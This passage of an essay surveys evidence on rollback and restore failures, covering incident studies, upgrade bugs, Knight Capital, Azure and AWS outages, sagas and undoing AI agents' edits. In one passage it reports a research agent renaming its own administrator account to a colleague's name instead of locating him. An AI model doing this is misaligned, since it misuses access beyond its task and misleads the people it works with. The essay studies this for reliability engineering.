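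In Georgiev's data, such incidents lasted a median of 185 minutes when they ended with a rollback and 210 minutes when they ended with a software fix. The averages were much further apart, at about six hours and 22 hours, because a few software fixes took many days. Rollback therefore seems useful mainly for avoiding very long outages, though the longest incident that ended with a rollback still lasted 35 hours.

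*Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, a Microsoft article by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, misreports a figure from the Teams study. It states that nearly 80% of incidents caused by faulty code or settings ended without a repair to either. Satarin's arithmetic shows that the figure is the share of all 152 incidents that ended this way, and most of those 152 had nothing to do with code or settings.

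### Why this is not a success rate

The studies divide by the number of incidents, not the number of rollbacks engineers attempted, so none of these percentages measures how often a rollback works.

Incident records alone don't show how often rollbacks work, because they can leave out rollbacks that fixed a problem before anyone opened an incident. Suppose two companies each had 20 serious incidents last year. At each company, engineers tried a rollback in ten of the incidents, and it ended four. Both companies would report that rollback ended 20% of their incidents, which is close to the published figures. But the first company also rolled back 90 faulty releases within minutes, before customers noticed, and nobody opened an incident. Its rollbacks worked 94 times out of 100, while those at the second company, which had no such quick rollbacks, worked four times out of ten.

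Quick successes do go missing from the real data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft's automated tools handle some problems before they affect customers, and they studied only serious incidents in depth. The Teams researchers excluded about 35% of incidents because nobody had written a complete postmortem for them. Engineers may write less about an incident that a rollback ended in ten minutes, but the slides don't show whether this happened.

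Failed rollbacks are also missing from the data. In *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues classified 156 serious incidents on a platform that runs language models, and recorded only the first action that worked for each one. If engineers tried a rollback that didn't help and then wrote a fix, the incident counts as a fix. The study has no category for rollback, so even successful rollbacks must be counted under other remedies. Chen and colleagues likewise gave each incident a single remedy, and the Teams study's list of reasons for delay has no entry for failed rollbacks.

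Leaving out quick successes makes rollback look worse than it is, while leaving out failed attempts, the cases that matter most to someone relying on it, makes it look better. Nobody can correct the figure without knowing how many of each are missing.

Some rollbacks also reverse changes that did no harm, so a count of rollbacks includes cases where there was nothing to recover from. *Backstitch* (2026), a paper on tracing requests through large systems, describes a June 2026 release after which a service's reported delays rose by about 300%. The service's owner rolled the release back, but customers' requests had been no slower than before. The release had included a measuring tool that recorded its own routine calls as if they were customers' requests.

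### A study that recorded failed attempts

Sillito and Kutomi (2020), in *Failures and Fixes*, provide rare evidence on rollbacks that went wrong, because they asked engineers what they did at each step. They studied 30 incidents, 15 from interviews with eight engineers and 15 from public reports. Rollback helped resolve five, but it was enough by itself in only one, where a web application had been left half installed. In the other four, engineers also had to do things like delete oversized log files, clear stored data or switch features back on.

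Two more attempts failed. In one, a fault in a new release put bad data in its cache, a temporary store that saves programs from fetching the same data repeatedly. The engineer on duty correctly suspected the release and began to roll it back. But the bad data was still in the cache, so the old version produced errors too. The engineer wasn't confident enough to ignore them, and abandoned the rollback. The team had to write and release a fix instead, and the incident took hours to resolve. In another incident in the same study, engineers rolled back and also cleared the caches, and that worked.

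In the other failed attempt, engineers rolled back a faulty setting during a database outage and caused a further failure. The rollback left a combination of settings that nobody had tested together, and they were incompatible.

That makes seven known attempts, two of which failed. In an eighth incident, engineers decided against a rollback because they couldn't see how the latest change could have caused the trouble, and later wished they had tried it. This incident doesn't count in judging the rollback mechanism itself, but it should probably count in deciding how much to rely on rollback, because a rollback was needed and no one tried it.

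Two failures in seven is 29%, but seven cases are too few to establish a general rate. Even if they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 71%, and they are not random. Sillito and Kutomi say that the engineers tended to recall notable incidents and that companies mostly publish reports about significant ones. One of the public reports matches GitLab's 2017 outage in every detail the paper gives, including the 300 GB. Sillito and Kutomi did not set out to produce statistics, and their study is useful because it shows how a rollback can fail. A collection of 123 failed upgrades can't provide a failure rate either, because it includes no successful upgrades.

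### What range does the evidence allow?

The table sets out what each source counted. The last column can't be read downwards as a series of estimates of the same thing.

| Source | Population | Event counted | Denominator | Funder or institution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veeam, 2021 report | 3,000 large organisations | Backup with errors or too slow; restore that missed its service level | All backups; all restores | Veeam, a backup vendor | 37%; 34%; multiplied to give 58% |
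| Channel Post MEA, on Veeam's 2026 report | More than 900 IT, security and risk leaders | Recovery of all affected data | Ransomware victims with affected operations or data | Veeam | 28% |
| Veeam, late 2024 survey | 115 US IT workers | Permanent loss of data | Apparently respondents, not restores | Veeam | 30% |
| Amvrosiadis and Bhadkamkar | More than 20,000 backup installations | Errors in backup-system jobs | 775 million jobs | University of Toronto and Veritas, a backup vendor | Misconfiguration caused most errors |
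| Satarin, on the Teams study | Microsoft Teams | Incident ended by rollback | 152 serious incidents with complete postmortems | Microsoft | 22.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Microsoft's generative AI services | Incident ended by rollback | Serious incidents, number withheld | Microsoft and universities | 15.2% |
| Georgiev | Public incident reports | Incident ended by rollback | 1,268 reports; the 299 that name a remedy | Delft University of Technology | 4.7%; 20% |
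| Sillito and Kutomi | 30 notable incidents | Rollback abandoned or harmful | Seven known attempts | Brigham Young University | Two |

These figures are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from a few percent to about a third for restores after an ordinary mistake that did not touch the backup. Much of that range depends on what counts as failure. The upper end comes from the 34% of restores that missed their service level, and applies to organisations that can't tolerate a late restore. Permanent loss must be rarer, since the 34% includes restores that were only slow. The lower end is based on the survey of 115 IT workers and a guess about how many restores each had attempted. Both ends depend on answers collected by a vendor, so the true rate could well be lower for a well-run organisation. It would be close to 100% for an organisation whose backups had failed silently, as GitLab's had,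 until somebody noticed.

When the same event can reach the backups, the ransomware results are the nearest comparison, and there 72% of victims failed to recover everything.

The evidence doesn't support even a rough range for how often rollbacks fail. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations*, a practitioner's guide to emergency measures for online services, warns that far too many teams believe their rollbacks are safe and find out otherwise during an outage. That opinion is plausible, but "far too many" could mean a tenth of teams or most of them.

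These sources also give no failure rate for restoring deleted records into a database that other people are still using, the task that took Atlassian two weeks. They give none for compensating actions, such as refunds and corrections, or for undoing the work of AI agents. An organisation can estimate its own rate from restore drills, and would need to even if good averages existed, because results differ so much between organisations. In Veeam's 2026 survey, 40% of the ransomware victims that had raised their security budgets recovered everything, compared with 16% of the others.

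## Why can a return to the old software version leave the fault in place?

A rollback replaces a program but not its data or workload. The old version has to run on the data the new one wrote, handle the requests now coming in, and work through any backlog. In Sillito and Kutomi's study, one rollback failed because of bad cached data. Sometimes the old version already contains the fault.

### The new version has changed the stored data

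Suppose the imaginary shop releases software that compresses each order before saving it. An hour later the checkout page starts to fail, and staff go back to the old version. The old version can't read compressed orders, so the last 100 are still stored but unreadable. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also uses compression as an example, and reports that the most common reason for being unable to roll back is a change in how programs write or exchange data.

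The most detailed evidence on such changes comes from *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which examined 123 reported upgrade failures in eight widely used open-source systems, including databases and file systems that run across many machines. It counted only faults that appear during an upgrade, not ordinary bugs in the new version. About two thirds of the failures arose because two versions made incompatible assumptions about the same data. The data passed between versions through storage in 60% of those cases and through network messages in 40%. Of the 112 failures that could be dated, 70 (63%) were discovered only after the new version's release.

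Stored data therefore accounts for roughly 46 of the 123 failures, or 37%, but this isn't the share of rollbacks that fail. In one case, a new version of Mesos, which distributes computing work among machines, expected an ID number in every saved file. The old version had never written one, so every worker machine crashed after the upgrade. A rollback would probably have worked, because the new version crashed while reading the old file, before changing it. Rollback becomes difficult once the new version has written data. Twenty of the 123 failures lost or corrupted data. The sample may contain too many failures that are hard to roll back, since, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, people may not report a failure they solved by returning to the old version.

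One of the worst cases, HDFS-5988, affected a file system that spreads large files over many machines. One machine keeps an index of all the files and saves it to disk from time to time. Newer versions of HDFS give every file a record called an inode, which the older index format did not have. Zhang and colleagues trace the failure through these steps:

1. An operator upgrades HDFS, and the new version loads the index that the old version saved.
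2. The new version detects the older format and recreates all the files in memory. It should also enter them in a table of inodes, but a bug makes it skip this.
3. Later, the new version saves the index in its own format. The table is empty, so the saved index has no inodes.
4. When HDFS next loads this index, loading fails because the inodes are missing, and all the files are lost.

After the upgrade, operators may see nothing wrong until the index fails to load. If they then put the old program back, it has no usable recent index, because the latest one is both damaged and in a newer format. They would need an index from before the upgrade, which lacks every file created since. Going back one or two saves would not help, because every index that the new version saved after such an upgrade was broken, according to the original bug report, Apache's *HDFS-5988*.

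Developers found the bug in internal testing, so the report isn't evidence that a customer lost data. Mai found in *HDFS-6130* that the developers' fix covered only some of the older formats, and that upgrading from an even earlier one still corrupted the index in the same way.

The people who write a change can also be wrong about whether it is reversible. In *Make HDFS-14617 (fsimage sub-sections) off by default*, HDFS developer O'Donnell explained that an index saved with a new feature would fail to load after a downgrade, correcting an earlier statement that older versions could load it. Operators could prevent the failure by switching the feature off and saving the index again before downgrading. O'Donnell thought these steps were simple but didn't expect operators to know about them, and proposed leaving the feature off by default.

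Network messages cause a different problem, because large services usually upgrade a few servers at a time and the two versions run side by side. AWS gives the example of servers that signal to each other every five seconds and close the connection if a signal is late. If a new version signals only every ten seconds, servers still on the old version cut off the upgraded ones. A gradual rollback produces the same mixture of versions, so the problem can return until the rollback finishes. Dumitraș's *Dependable, Online Upgrades in Distributed Systems* describes a subtler case, in which an upgrade moves a task from the server to the customer's browser. While both versions run, the task may happen twice or not at all, without any error message.

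Testing has not removed these faults even from mature systems. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that fills an old version of a database with random data, upgrades it and looks for failures. Each upgrade takes tens of seconds or minutes, so the tool upgrades only when the stored data has an unusual structure in a format that differs between the versions. It found 15 previously unknown failures of this kind in the latest stable versions of HDFS and two databases, Cassandra and HBase, and developers have confirmed eight of them. Six of the 15 crash the whole cluster of machines, and four lose or corrupt data.

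Some upgrade faults appear only under very specific conditions. In an older Cassandra fault that Han and colleagues use as an example, a request for one row returned two after an upgrade, but only if the row ended exactly where a storage block ended and somebody had deleted the table's last column. A team could upgrade a test database many times without creating that combination.

AWS avoids many such problems by splitting a format change into two releases. The first release can read both formats but still writes the old one. After a few days, once staff have checked that every server has the first release, the second starts writing the new format. AWS can safely roll back either release by itself, but rolling back both is unsafe once the second has written any data, because the original software can't read the new format. A policy that lets an AI agent release software because "we can always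 roll back" would therefore need to specify which version the agent can go back to, and until when.

### The saved version contains the fault

Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service, receives internet traffic for customers' websites at more than 200 locations and passes it on. Customers often change their settings, such as routing rules, and expect the changes to take effect worldwide within minutes. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that Microsoft released these changes in stages and automatically checked for errors and delays at each one. When a change passed every stage, the system saved the resulting configuration as the "last known good" snapshot for use in automatic rollbacks.

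On 29 October 2025, this process saved a faulty configuration. Two versions of Microsoft's management software had handled a sequence of customers' changes and produced settings incompatible with the servers. The servers loaded the settings without trouble, so every check passed. The servers crashed later, when a background process removed the old settings and triggered another bug. By then, the faulty settings were at every location and in the snapshot.

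The configuration was "known good" only because it had passed checks that ended too early to reveal the fault. Brooker (2022) points out that staged releases assume problems will appear soon enough to be caught during the wait between stages. The number of old copies an organisation needs depends on the same assumption. If the shop saved its settings every ten minutes and a fault took an hour to appear, about six of its latest copies would contain the fault, and a system that kept only the latest copy would have nothing safe to return to.

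During the outage, Microsoft told customers that it had begun to deploy its last known good configuration, according to notices relayed by the IT provider Centrilogic in *Azure Front Door* (2025). The blogger mohitmishra786 writes in *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure and Global Service* that engineers first had to edit the snapshot by hand. This account is second-hand, but it fits Microsoft's statement that the faulty settings had reached the snapshot.

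A clean configuration did not end the outage quickly, because the crash had stopped the main process on the servers. Restarting it meant loading hundreds of thousands of customers' configurations from scratch, which took about 4.5 hours. Microsoft considers about ten minutes a practical target for returning to a good configuration.

Microsoft blocked customers' changes for a week while it put new safeguards in place. Servers now finish processing new settings before the change moves to the next stage, so a fault of this kind should appear within ten seconds. Engineers can return to any earlier snapshot with one click instead of relying on the latest one. If the main process crashes, the processes that handle traffic keep running on the settings they already have. A local copy of the configurations cut restart time to about an hour, and Microsoft aimed to reduce it to under ten minutes by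 March 2026.

Microsoft also planned to give each server a separate process, called the Food Taster, that would load new settings first and handle no customer traffic, so bad settings could crash it without customers noticing. Some of Microsoft's own critical services moved to a separate group of servers running on a day-old configuration, which leaves a day for a fault to appear elsewhere first.

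Because of the extra stages and longer waits, a customer's change took about 45 minutes to spread worldwide, up from between five and ten. Microsoft hoped to shorten that time once the Food Taster was running.

### The old version has a fault of its own

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a faulty software release, and its attempt to remove the release made the problem worse. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US securities regulator (the SEC), describes what happened.

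Knight used an automatic router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. The router still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything had started it, but nothing started it for seven years.

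In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July technicians installed the code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. They missed one server, and nobody checked their work.

The exchange's programme began on 1 August, and flagged orders started to arrive. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while processing 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

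While the router was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This was understandable, because the trouble had begun on the new code's first day in use. But the orders still carried the flag, which started Power Peg on the old code, so these seven servers began running it like the eighth. The SEC says this worsened the problem but gives no separate figure for the added losses.

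The old software had been safe in July only because no flagged orders arrived then. Removing the new code returned the servers to their July state, but the flagged orders kept arriving. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the damage even if nobody yet understood the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect it.

Out-of-date settings can cause similar trouble when software reinstates them by accident. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an automatic system that maintains the list of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. On 19 October 2025, one part of this system was running unusually late and wrote an old list over a newer one. It had checked before starting that its list was the newer of the two, but this was no longer true by the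 time it wrote the list. Another part then deleted the old list as obsolete. That left DynamoDB with no addresses in AWS's Northern Virginia region, so other programs couldn't connect to it there.

### The overload continues after its cause has gone

AWS had restored all of DynamoDB's addresses by 2:25 the next morning, but customers still couldn't start new virtual machines in the region. The system that manages AWS's physical servers must use DynamoDB to renew a record for each server every few minutes, and many records had expired during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all, and each renewal took so long that it timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for ending it. At 4:14 engineers began to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines, which emptied the queues. The last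 records were renewed by 5:28, but the service didn't recover fully until the afternoon.

This is a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its trigger has gone because the system's response to the overload creates more work. If a faulty release triggered the overload, rolling the release back can leave the overload in place. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied how often such failures occur and how they end.

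Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A temporary problem cuts its capacity to 600. Suppose the programs sending the requests wait one second for an answer and, if none comes, send the request once more.

When 700 requests arrive each second and the server handles 600, the queue grows by 100 a second. After six seconds it holds 600 requests, which is one second's work. From then on, new requests time out before the server reaches them and the senders retry them, which soon doubles the load to 1,400 requests a second.

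Engineers now fix the original problem, and capacity returns to 1,000 requests a second. But 1,400 requests are still arriving each second, so the queue grows by 400 a second. The server spends its time on requests that have already timed out, and the senders keep repeating their requests because they get no answers in time. If the engineers had acted within the first five seconds, the queue would have cleared by itself.

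In this simplified model, where every request times out, the overload sustains itself if

L × (1 + r) > C

where L is the normal load, r is the number of times a program repeats each request, and C is the server's full capacity. Here, 700 × 2 = 1,400, which is more than 1,000. If the normal load were only 450, repeated requests would raise it to 900, and the server would catch up without help. To end the overload at the higher load, engineers can stop the repeats, which brings the load back to 700. They can also turn customers away until fewer than 500 new requests arrive each second.

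Companies knowingly run systems in this vulnerable range because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, though a few are uncertain because the reports lacked detail. Repeated requests sustained more than half of them. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, including faulty releases and settings, or unnoticed bugs. People would normally try a rollback for such problems, yet engineers rolled back a setting in only three of the 21 cases, and in all three they also took other steps, such as restarting servers or reducing the load.

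According to the same study, at least four of 15 major AWS outages fit the pattern. Qian, Fan and colleagues counted five of 15 in *Vicious Cycles in Distributed Software Systems*, using a related definition in which a fault degrades the system and the degradation causes more such faults. AWS has since published summaries of three more major incidents, including the DynamoDB outage. Adding that outage gives five or six out of 18, or about 30%, even if neither of the other two qualifies.

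This share applies only to AWS's most serious outages. Metastable failures are rare overall but a common cause of widely reported cloud outages, according to *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025). This is partly because an overload that clears by itself seldom becomes a major outage. These failures should still count for more than their frequency suggests in deciding how much to rely on rollback, because they tend to last a long time. Where reports gave a duration, Huang and colleagues found that four to ten hours was the most common range.

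Automatic recovery often keeps the cycle going. Qian and colleagues studied 33 cases in open-source systems, and in 60% of them error-handling code interfered with normal work and caused more errors. In one case, the controlling machine of a 600-machine cluster missed a routine signal from a storage machine and treated that machine as dead. It began arranging new copies of the more than 10,000 blocks of data stored there. This work kept it too busy to process signals from other machines, so it treated them as dead too, until the whole cluster crashed.

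A similar loop disrupted Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service in Sweden for almost six hours on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that a routine release emptied an internal service's caches at the busiest time of day. This and two other bugs raised traffic to a supporting service to about 20 times its normal level. The supporting service ran out of network connections, and its machines failed an automatic health check that required them to reach a database. The system restarted each machine that failed, which left fewer machines to do the work.

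Adding machines and computing power did not help. The service recovered only after engineers changed the health check so it no longer depended on the database. About half an hour later, they traced the extra traffic to the release. Even if they had found this link sooner, a rollback might have emptied the caches again.

### When does going back a version work?

A return to the old version works best when few servers have the new one and the fault appears quickly. Companies therefore release software in stages. They start with a small group of servers and return to the old version automatically if errors rise. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes replacing at most a third of a system's servers at a time. The rest keep running the old version, so engineers can see that it still works with current data and requests. Microsoft's staged releases of new Front Door software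 take two to three weeks.

Faults that a staged release stops early rarely appear in public incident reports. One exception is a faulty Front Door configuration from 7 October 2025, which the staged checks blocked. Two days later, engineers bypassed the checks while cleaning up the blocked data by hand, and the faulty configuration spread and disrupted the service, mainly in Europe and Africa. Tiwari and colleagues report that maintenance work must now go through the same stages as any other change.

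Releasing in stages reduces the number of customers a fault can reach but, as Brooker notes, doesn't make the fault less likely. A staged release also reveals only faults that the current traffic can trigger. Knight installed its code over several days, but the exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August, so the earlier stages couldn't reveal what a flagged order would do on a server without the new code.

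Teams can also test the rollback itself. DynamoDB's developers, quoted by Willison (2022), write that a rollback may not restore the original state and that tests often omit rollback. Before every release, they install the new version on a test system, roll it back, and check that everything still works. AWS recommends upgrading half the test servers, then the rest, and then rolling back in the same two steps. Each stage should last long enough for every background job to run at least once. Some of AWS's earlier tests missed faults because they used a single server or upgraded all the servers together, so the old and new versions never ran side by side.

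Such a test would have exposed the shop's unreadable orders at once. It might have exposed the Front Door fault if the testers had made the same changes in the same order and waited for the background clean-up. At Knight, testers would have had to send flagged orders to servers that had gone back to the old code. They would probably have thought of this only if they knew Power Peg was still there. A metastable failure would appear only if the test system was about as heavily loaded, relative to its capacity, as the live one.

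Rollback did end a large Azure outage on 30 September 2026, the day after the failure in Sweden. Microsoft had earlier released a change that slowed the service supplying settings to its network gateways, which connect customers' networks to Azure. The change caused no outage until a temporary pause on gateway updates expired. Many gateways then restarted within a short time and requested their settings, and the slower service couldn't keep up.

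Some gateways lost their connections because they had restarted without settings. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, they loaded the last known good settings from their own storage and reconnected. Unlike the Front Door snapshot, these copies were sound, because the fault was in the service that delivered the settings.

Meanwhile, engineers paused the updates, moved traffic elsewhere and tried to add capacity, which helped only temporarily. At 23:55 UTC, almost three and a half hours after the trouble began, they identified the earlier change as a cause. They started the rollback in one region at 01:15, nearly five hours into the outage, checked that it worked there, and then extended it to the others. The outage was over by 02:15, an hour after the rollback began.

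## What stays changed after the data has been restored?

Even an undo that works as designed may not return people to where they would have been without the mistake. It may erase legitimate work they have done since, and it can't recall anything that has left the system, such as an email or a payment. If the imaginary shop's operators rewind the whole server to 13:59, they also erase the shop's record of the 40 refunds, although the customers still have the money.

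### Three ways to undo an edit

The eight trials in which restoring a whole file erased a colleague's work were among 48 that Waghmare and Sufi ran to compare three ways of undoing an agent's edit. The other two were a guard, which restores the saved copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit, and a three-way merge, which removes only the agent's changes. These trials tested actual recovery, whereas another part of the paper labels agents' tools by reversibility and counts the approvals those labels would require.

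The experimenters tried each method on four short text files in four situations. In one situation, the program failed to save a copy beforehand, so the rules of the experiment stopped the agent from editing the file. The table excludes those 12 trials and gives the results of the other 36.

| After the agent's edit | Whole-file restore | Guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edited the file | Removed the agent's edit, 4 of 4 | Removed the agent's edit, 4 of 4 | Removed the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |
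| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Removed only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |

The whole-file restore removed the agent's edit every time, but it also deleted everything the colleague had written. The merge removed the edit in eight of 12 trials and the guard removed it in four, and neither lost any of the colleague's work. But when a method leaves the file alone, the agent's mistake stays there until a person fixes it. All three methods did equally well on files that only the agent had touched, so the choice between them matters most where agents and people share files.

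The four files differed only in their characters and line endings, so each cell of the table is closer to one test than to four. The colleague always finished editing before the undo began, but in a busy system somebody could save a change between the guard's check and the restore. AWS's automatic system overwrote a newer address list through a similar gap in October 2025.

A merge also combines edits by their position in the text, without taking their meaning into account. Suppose an agent wrongly moves a meeting to Friday in the first paragraph of a plan, and a colleague then adds further down that the caterers will come on Friday. The merge would restore the correct day in the first paragraph, but the plan would still say that the caterers are coming on Friday.

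### A perfect match with data missing

Waghmare and Sufi ran similar tests on Git and on SQLite, a small database program built into many applications. They used six tools in 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts, and got the same 32 results when they repeated all the tests. In one scenario, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the experimenters undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database exactly to its earlier state but also deleted the colleague's row.

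The restored database matched the original exactly because the row was gone. A restore returns the database to its state before the agent's change, so it also removes the colleague's later change. People usually want to undo the agent's change and keep the colleague's. Comparing the restored database with the original can't reveal lost later work, because the two match whether or not the colleague changed anything.

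In this scenario b(S) doesn't exist, because nobody can add a row to a table that was never created. The colleague's work depended on the agent's mistake, and a person had to decide what to do with it. A guard added to check for later changes kept the table and the row in both trials.

A correct undo can also fail a comparison with the backup. In another scenario, the agent changed one row and the colleague changed a different one. The experimenters restored the saved value of the agent's row, which removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's. The database then correctly differed from its original state. A restore drill that only compares the result with the backup would fail this undo, although it would pass the one that lost a row.

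Some of the other differences were minor. Deleting a table with automatic numbering left behind an empty internal table that SQLite had created for the counters. In Git, people can select only some of their changes to a file for the next saved version. After an agent cleared such a selection, adding the file back selected all of its changes. The file was intact, but somebody would have had to redo the selection.

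Recovering unsaved work depended on details that a person approving an action would seldom know. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing half-written text, then opened the same addresses afresh. Only a page that saved every change as the user typed returned the final draft. A page that had saved once returned the text from that save, and the others were empty.

Reopening the closed tab with the browser's own command worked better in Chromium and Firefox, which recovered the final text from every plain text box. Safari recovered only what the page had stored permanently on the computer. All three browsers lost unsaved text in rich-text editors, the kind with buttons for bold and italics. The experimenters operated Safari differently from the other two, so the comparison doesn't prove that the browsers themselves caused the difference. Still, the effect of closing a tab could range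 from harmless to permanent, depending on how the page was built.

### GitHub, October 2018

Two sets of legitimate work can also conflict when nobody has deleted anything. At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, GitHub, a software hosting service like GitLab, lost the connection between its main US East Coast data centre and its network hub there. Engineers replacing faulty equipment had broken the link, which came back after 43 seconds. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains why the service took 24 hours and 11 minutes to recover.

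During the break, an automatic system made the West Coast databases the main ones, and GitHub's applications began writing to them as soon as the connection returned. But the East Coast databases had accepted a few seconds of changes that never reached the West, so each side now had changes the other lacked. By the time the engineers understood this, the West Coast databases had recorded nearly 40 minutes of customers' work.

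Switching back to the East Coast would have discarded the data written in those 40 minutes. GitHub decided to keep that data and rebuild the East Coast databases to include it. It knew the site would be unusable for many people in the meantime, because applications in the East had to send most of their database requests across the country. It also paused webhook notifications and the building of customers' web pages to avoid endangering data it had already received.

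The engineers loaded backups, which GitHub made every four hours, onto the East Coast servers and then copied over the newer changes from the West. GitHub tested this restore procedure at least once a day, but had never needed it to rebuild a whole group of databases. At 06:51 the engineers announced that recovery would take about two more hours. They had assumed that the copies would catch up at a steady rate, but people in Europe and America were starting work and making more changes. The copies did not catch up until 16:24.

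That left the few seconds of changes from the East Coast, which numbered 954 in one of the busiest groups of databases. When GitHub published its analysis nine days after the outage began, its staff were still working out which changes they could merge automatically and which they would have to ask users about. Users had already repeated some of the changes themselves, so restoring the originals could have created duplicates.

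GitHub says it ultimately lost no user data. However, more than five million webhook messages built up while delivery was paused, and the system discarded about 200,000 of them because they had exceeded an internal time limit. The underlying information was safe in the database, but a customer whose system was waiting for one of those messages may never have learned of the event that triggered it.

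### Actions that offset other actions

A restore changes only the system that the stored copy covers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the company chat, then sent the question to somebody else and waited for an answer until the run ended. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would leave the account renamed and the message delivered.

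Wang and colleagues used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to this analysis, restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 runs (37%). In 56 of the other 60, the main obstacle was a faulty plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again, rather than effects on the outside world.

The usual way to deal with an effect outside the system is a compensating action, an idea that database theory defines precisely. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all, and other users normally can't see the changes until the transaction finishes. Cancelling it halfway is easy because nobody has acted on the result. But a transaction that takes hours locks data for that whole time, and shorter transactions that need the data have to wait.

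In *SAGAS* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each takes effect immediately, and other users can work in between. If the sequence can't finish, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already taken. The drawback is that other users can see and use the results of the early steps before anyone knows whether the later ones will succeed.

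Suppose a travel agency arranges a trip in three steps:

1. It pays an airline $400 for a seat. It can cancel later, but the airline keeps $50.
2. It pays a hotel $300. It can cancel without charge until 18:00.
3. It tries to reserve a car, and none is available.

The customer doesn't want the trip without a car, so the agency cancels the hotel and the flight, and the customer gets back $650 of the $700. The seat was the last one on the plane, and while the agency held it, another traveller saw that the flight was full and bought a train ticket instead. The refunds nearly restore the customer's original position but don't help the other traveller.

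Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, recommends recording how to undo each step when carrying it out, so that the system has the information it needs to reverse the earlier steps if a later one fails. The reversals don't have to follow the exact reverse order, and some may be able to run in parallel. The travel agency could cancel the flight and the hotel at the same time, provided it had kept both booking numbers.

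A compensation can itself fail. If the agency sends the hotel a cancellation at 17:55 and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the hotel missed the request or only the reply was lost. If it does nothing, the customer may have to pay for the room. If it sends the request again, the hotel may refund the money twice, unless both requests carry the same reference number and the hotel checks for repeats. If the first request never arrived and the hotel's system is down until 18:10, free cancellation will have ended by then. The customer will lose $350 instead of $50, even though the booking was cheap to reverse when the agency made it a few hours earlier.

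Long sagas are more exposed to this than short ones. If each compensation works 98% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all of them work after ten steps is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so nearly one reversal in five would leave something for a person to fix. The 98% is invented, and shared causes could change the result considerably (a payment company's outage would block all the refunds together).

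In one of the SQLite tests, the compensation could not be applied. SQLite's rollback command couldn't undo the agent's changes because the agent's tool had committed each one before reporting back. Waghmare and Sufi therefore wrote a reverse update as the compensation, which would restore the old value only if the row still contained the agent's value. When a colleague had changed the same row in the meantime, the update matched no rows and left the colleague's value in place. But databases don't treat an update that changes no rows as an error, so a program that only watches for errors would record the compensation as complete.

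Developers have since built agent systems on sagas, so these weaknesses matter for AI agents too. A program can reliably carry out a prepared refund, but somebody has to prepare it, and it will only be as good as their understanding of what the original action did.

### Rewind, repair, replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email store that tried to overcome both limits. It kept the work people had done since a mistake, and it had a plan for messages they had already read. A program between the users and the mail server recorded every request that changed or displayed mail. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly, and it starts to delete good messages. The operator then recovers in three stages:

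1. **Rewind.** The system returns the whole server, from the operating system to the stored mail, to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The operator corrects the filter, and may change anything else on the server.
3. **Replay.** The system repeats the recorded requests and incoming deliveries on the repaired server.

Brown and Patterson's system replayed what people had asked for, such as "delete this message", and not the changes the faulty server had made to the stored mail. During the replay, incoming mail goes through the corrected filter, and the good messages reach their readers. In the earlier notation, the system goes back to S and applies b again, without a. A PostgreSQL log, by contrast, records the changes the database made, so replaying it past a deletion deletes the data again.

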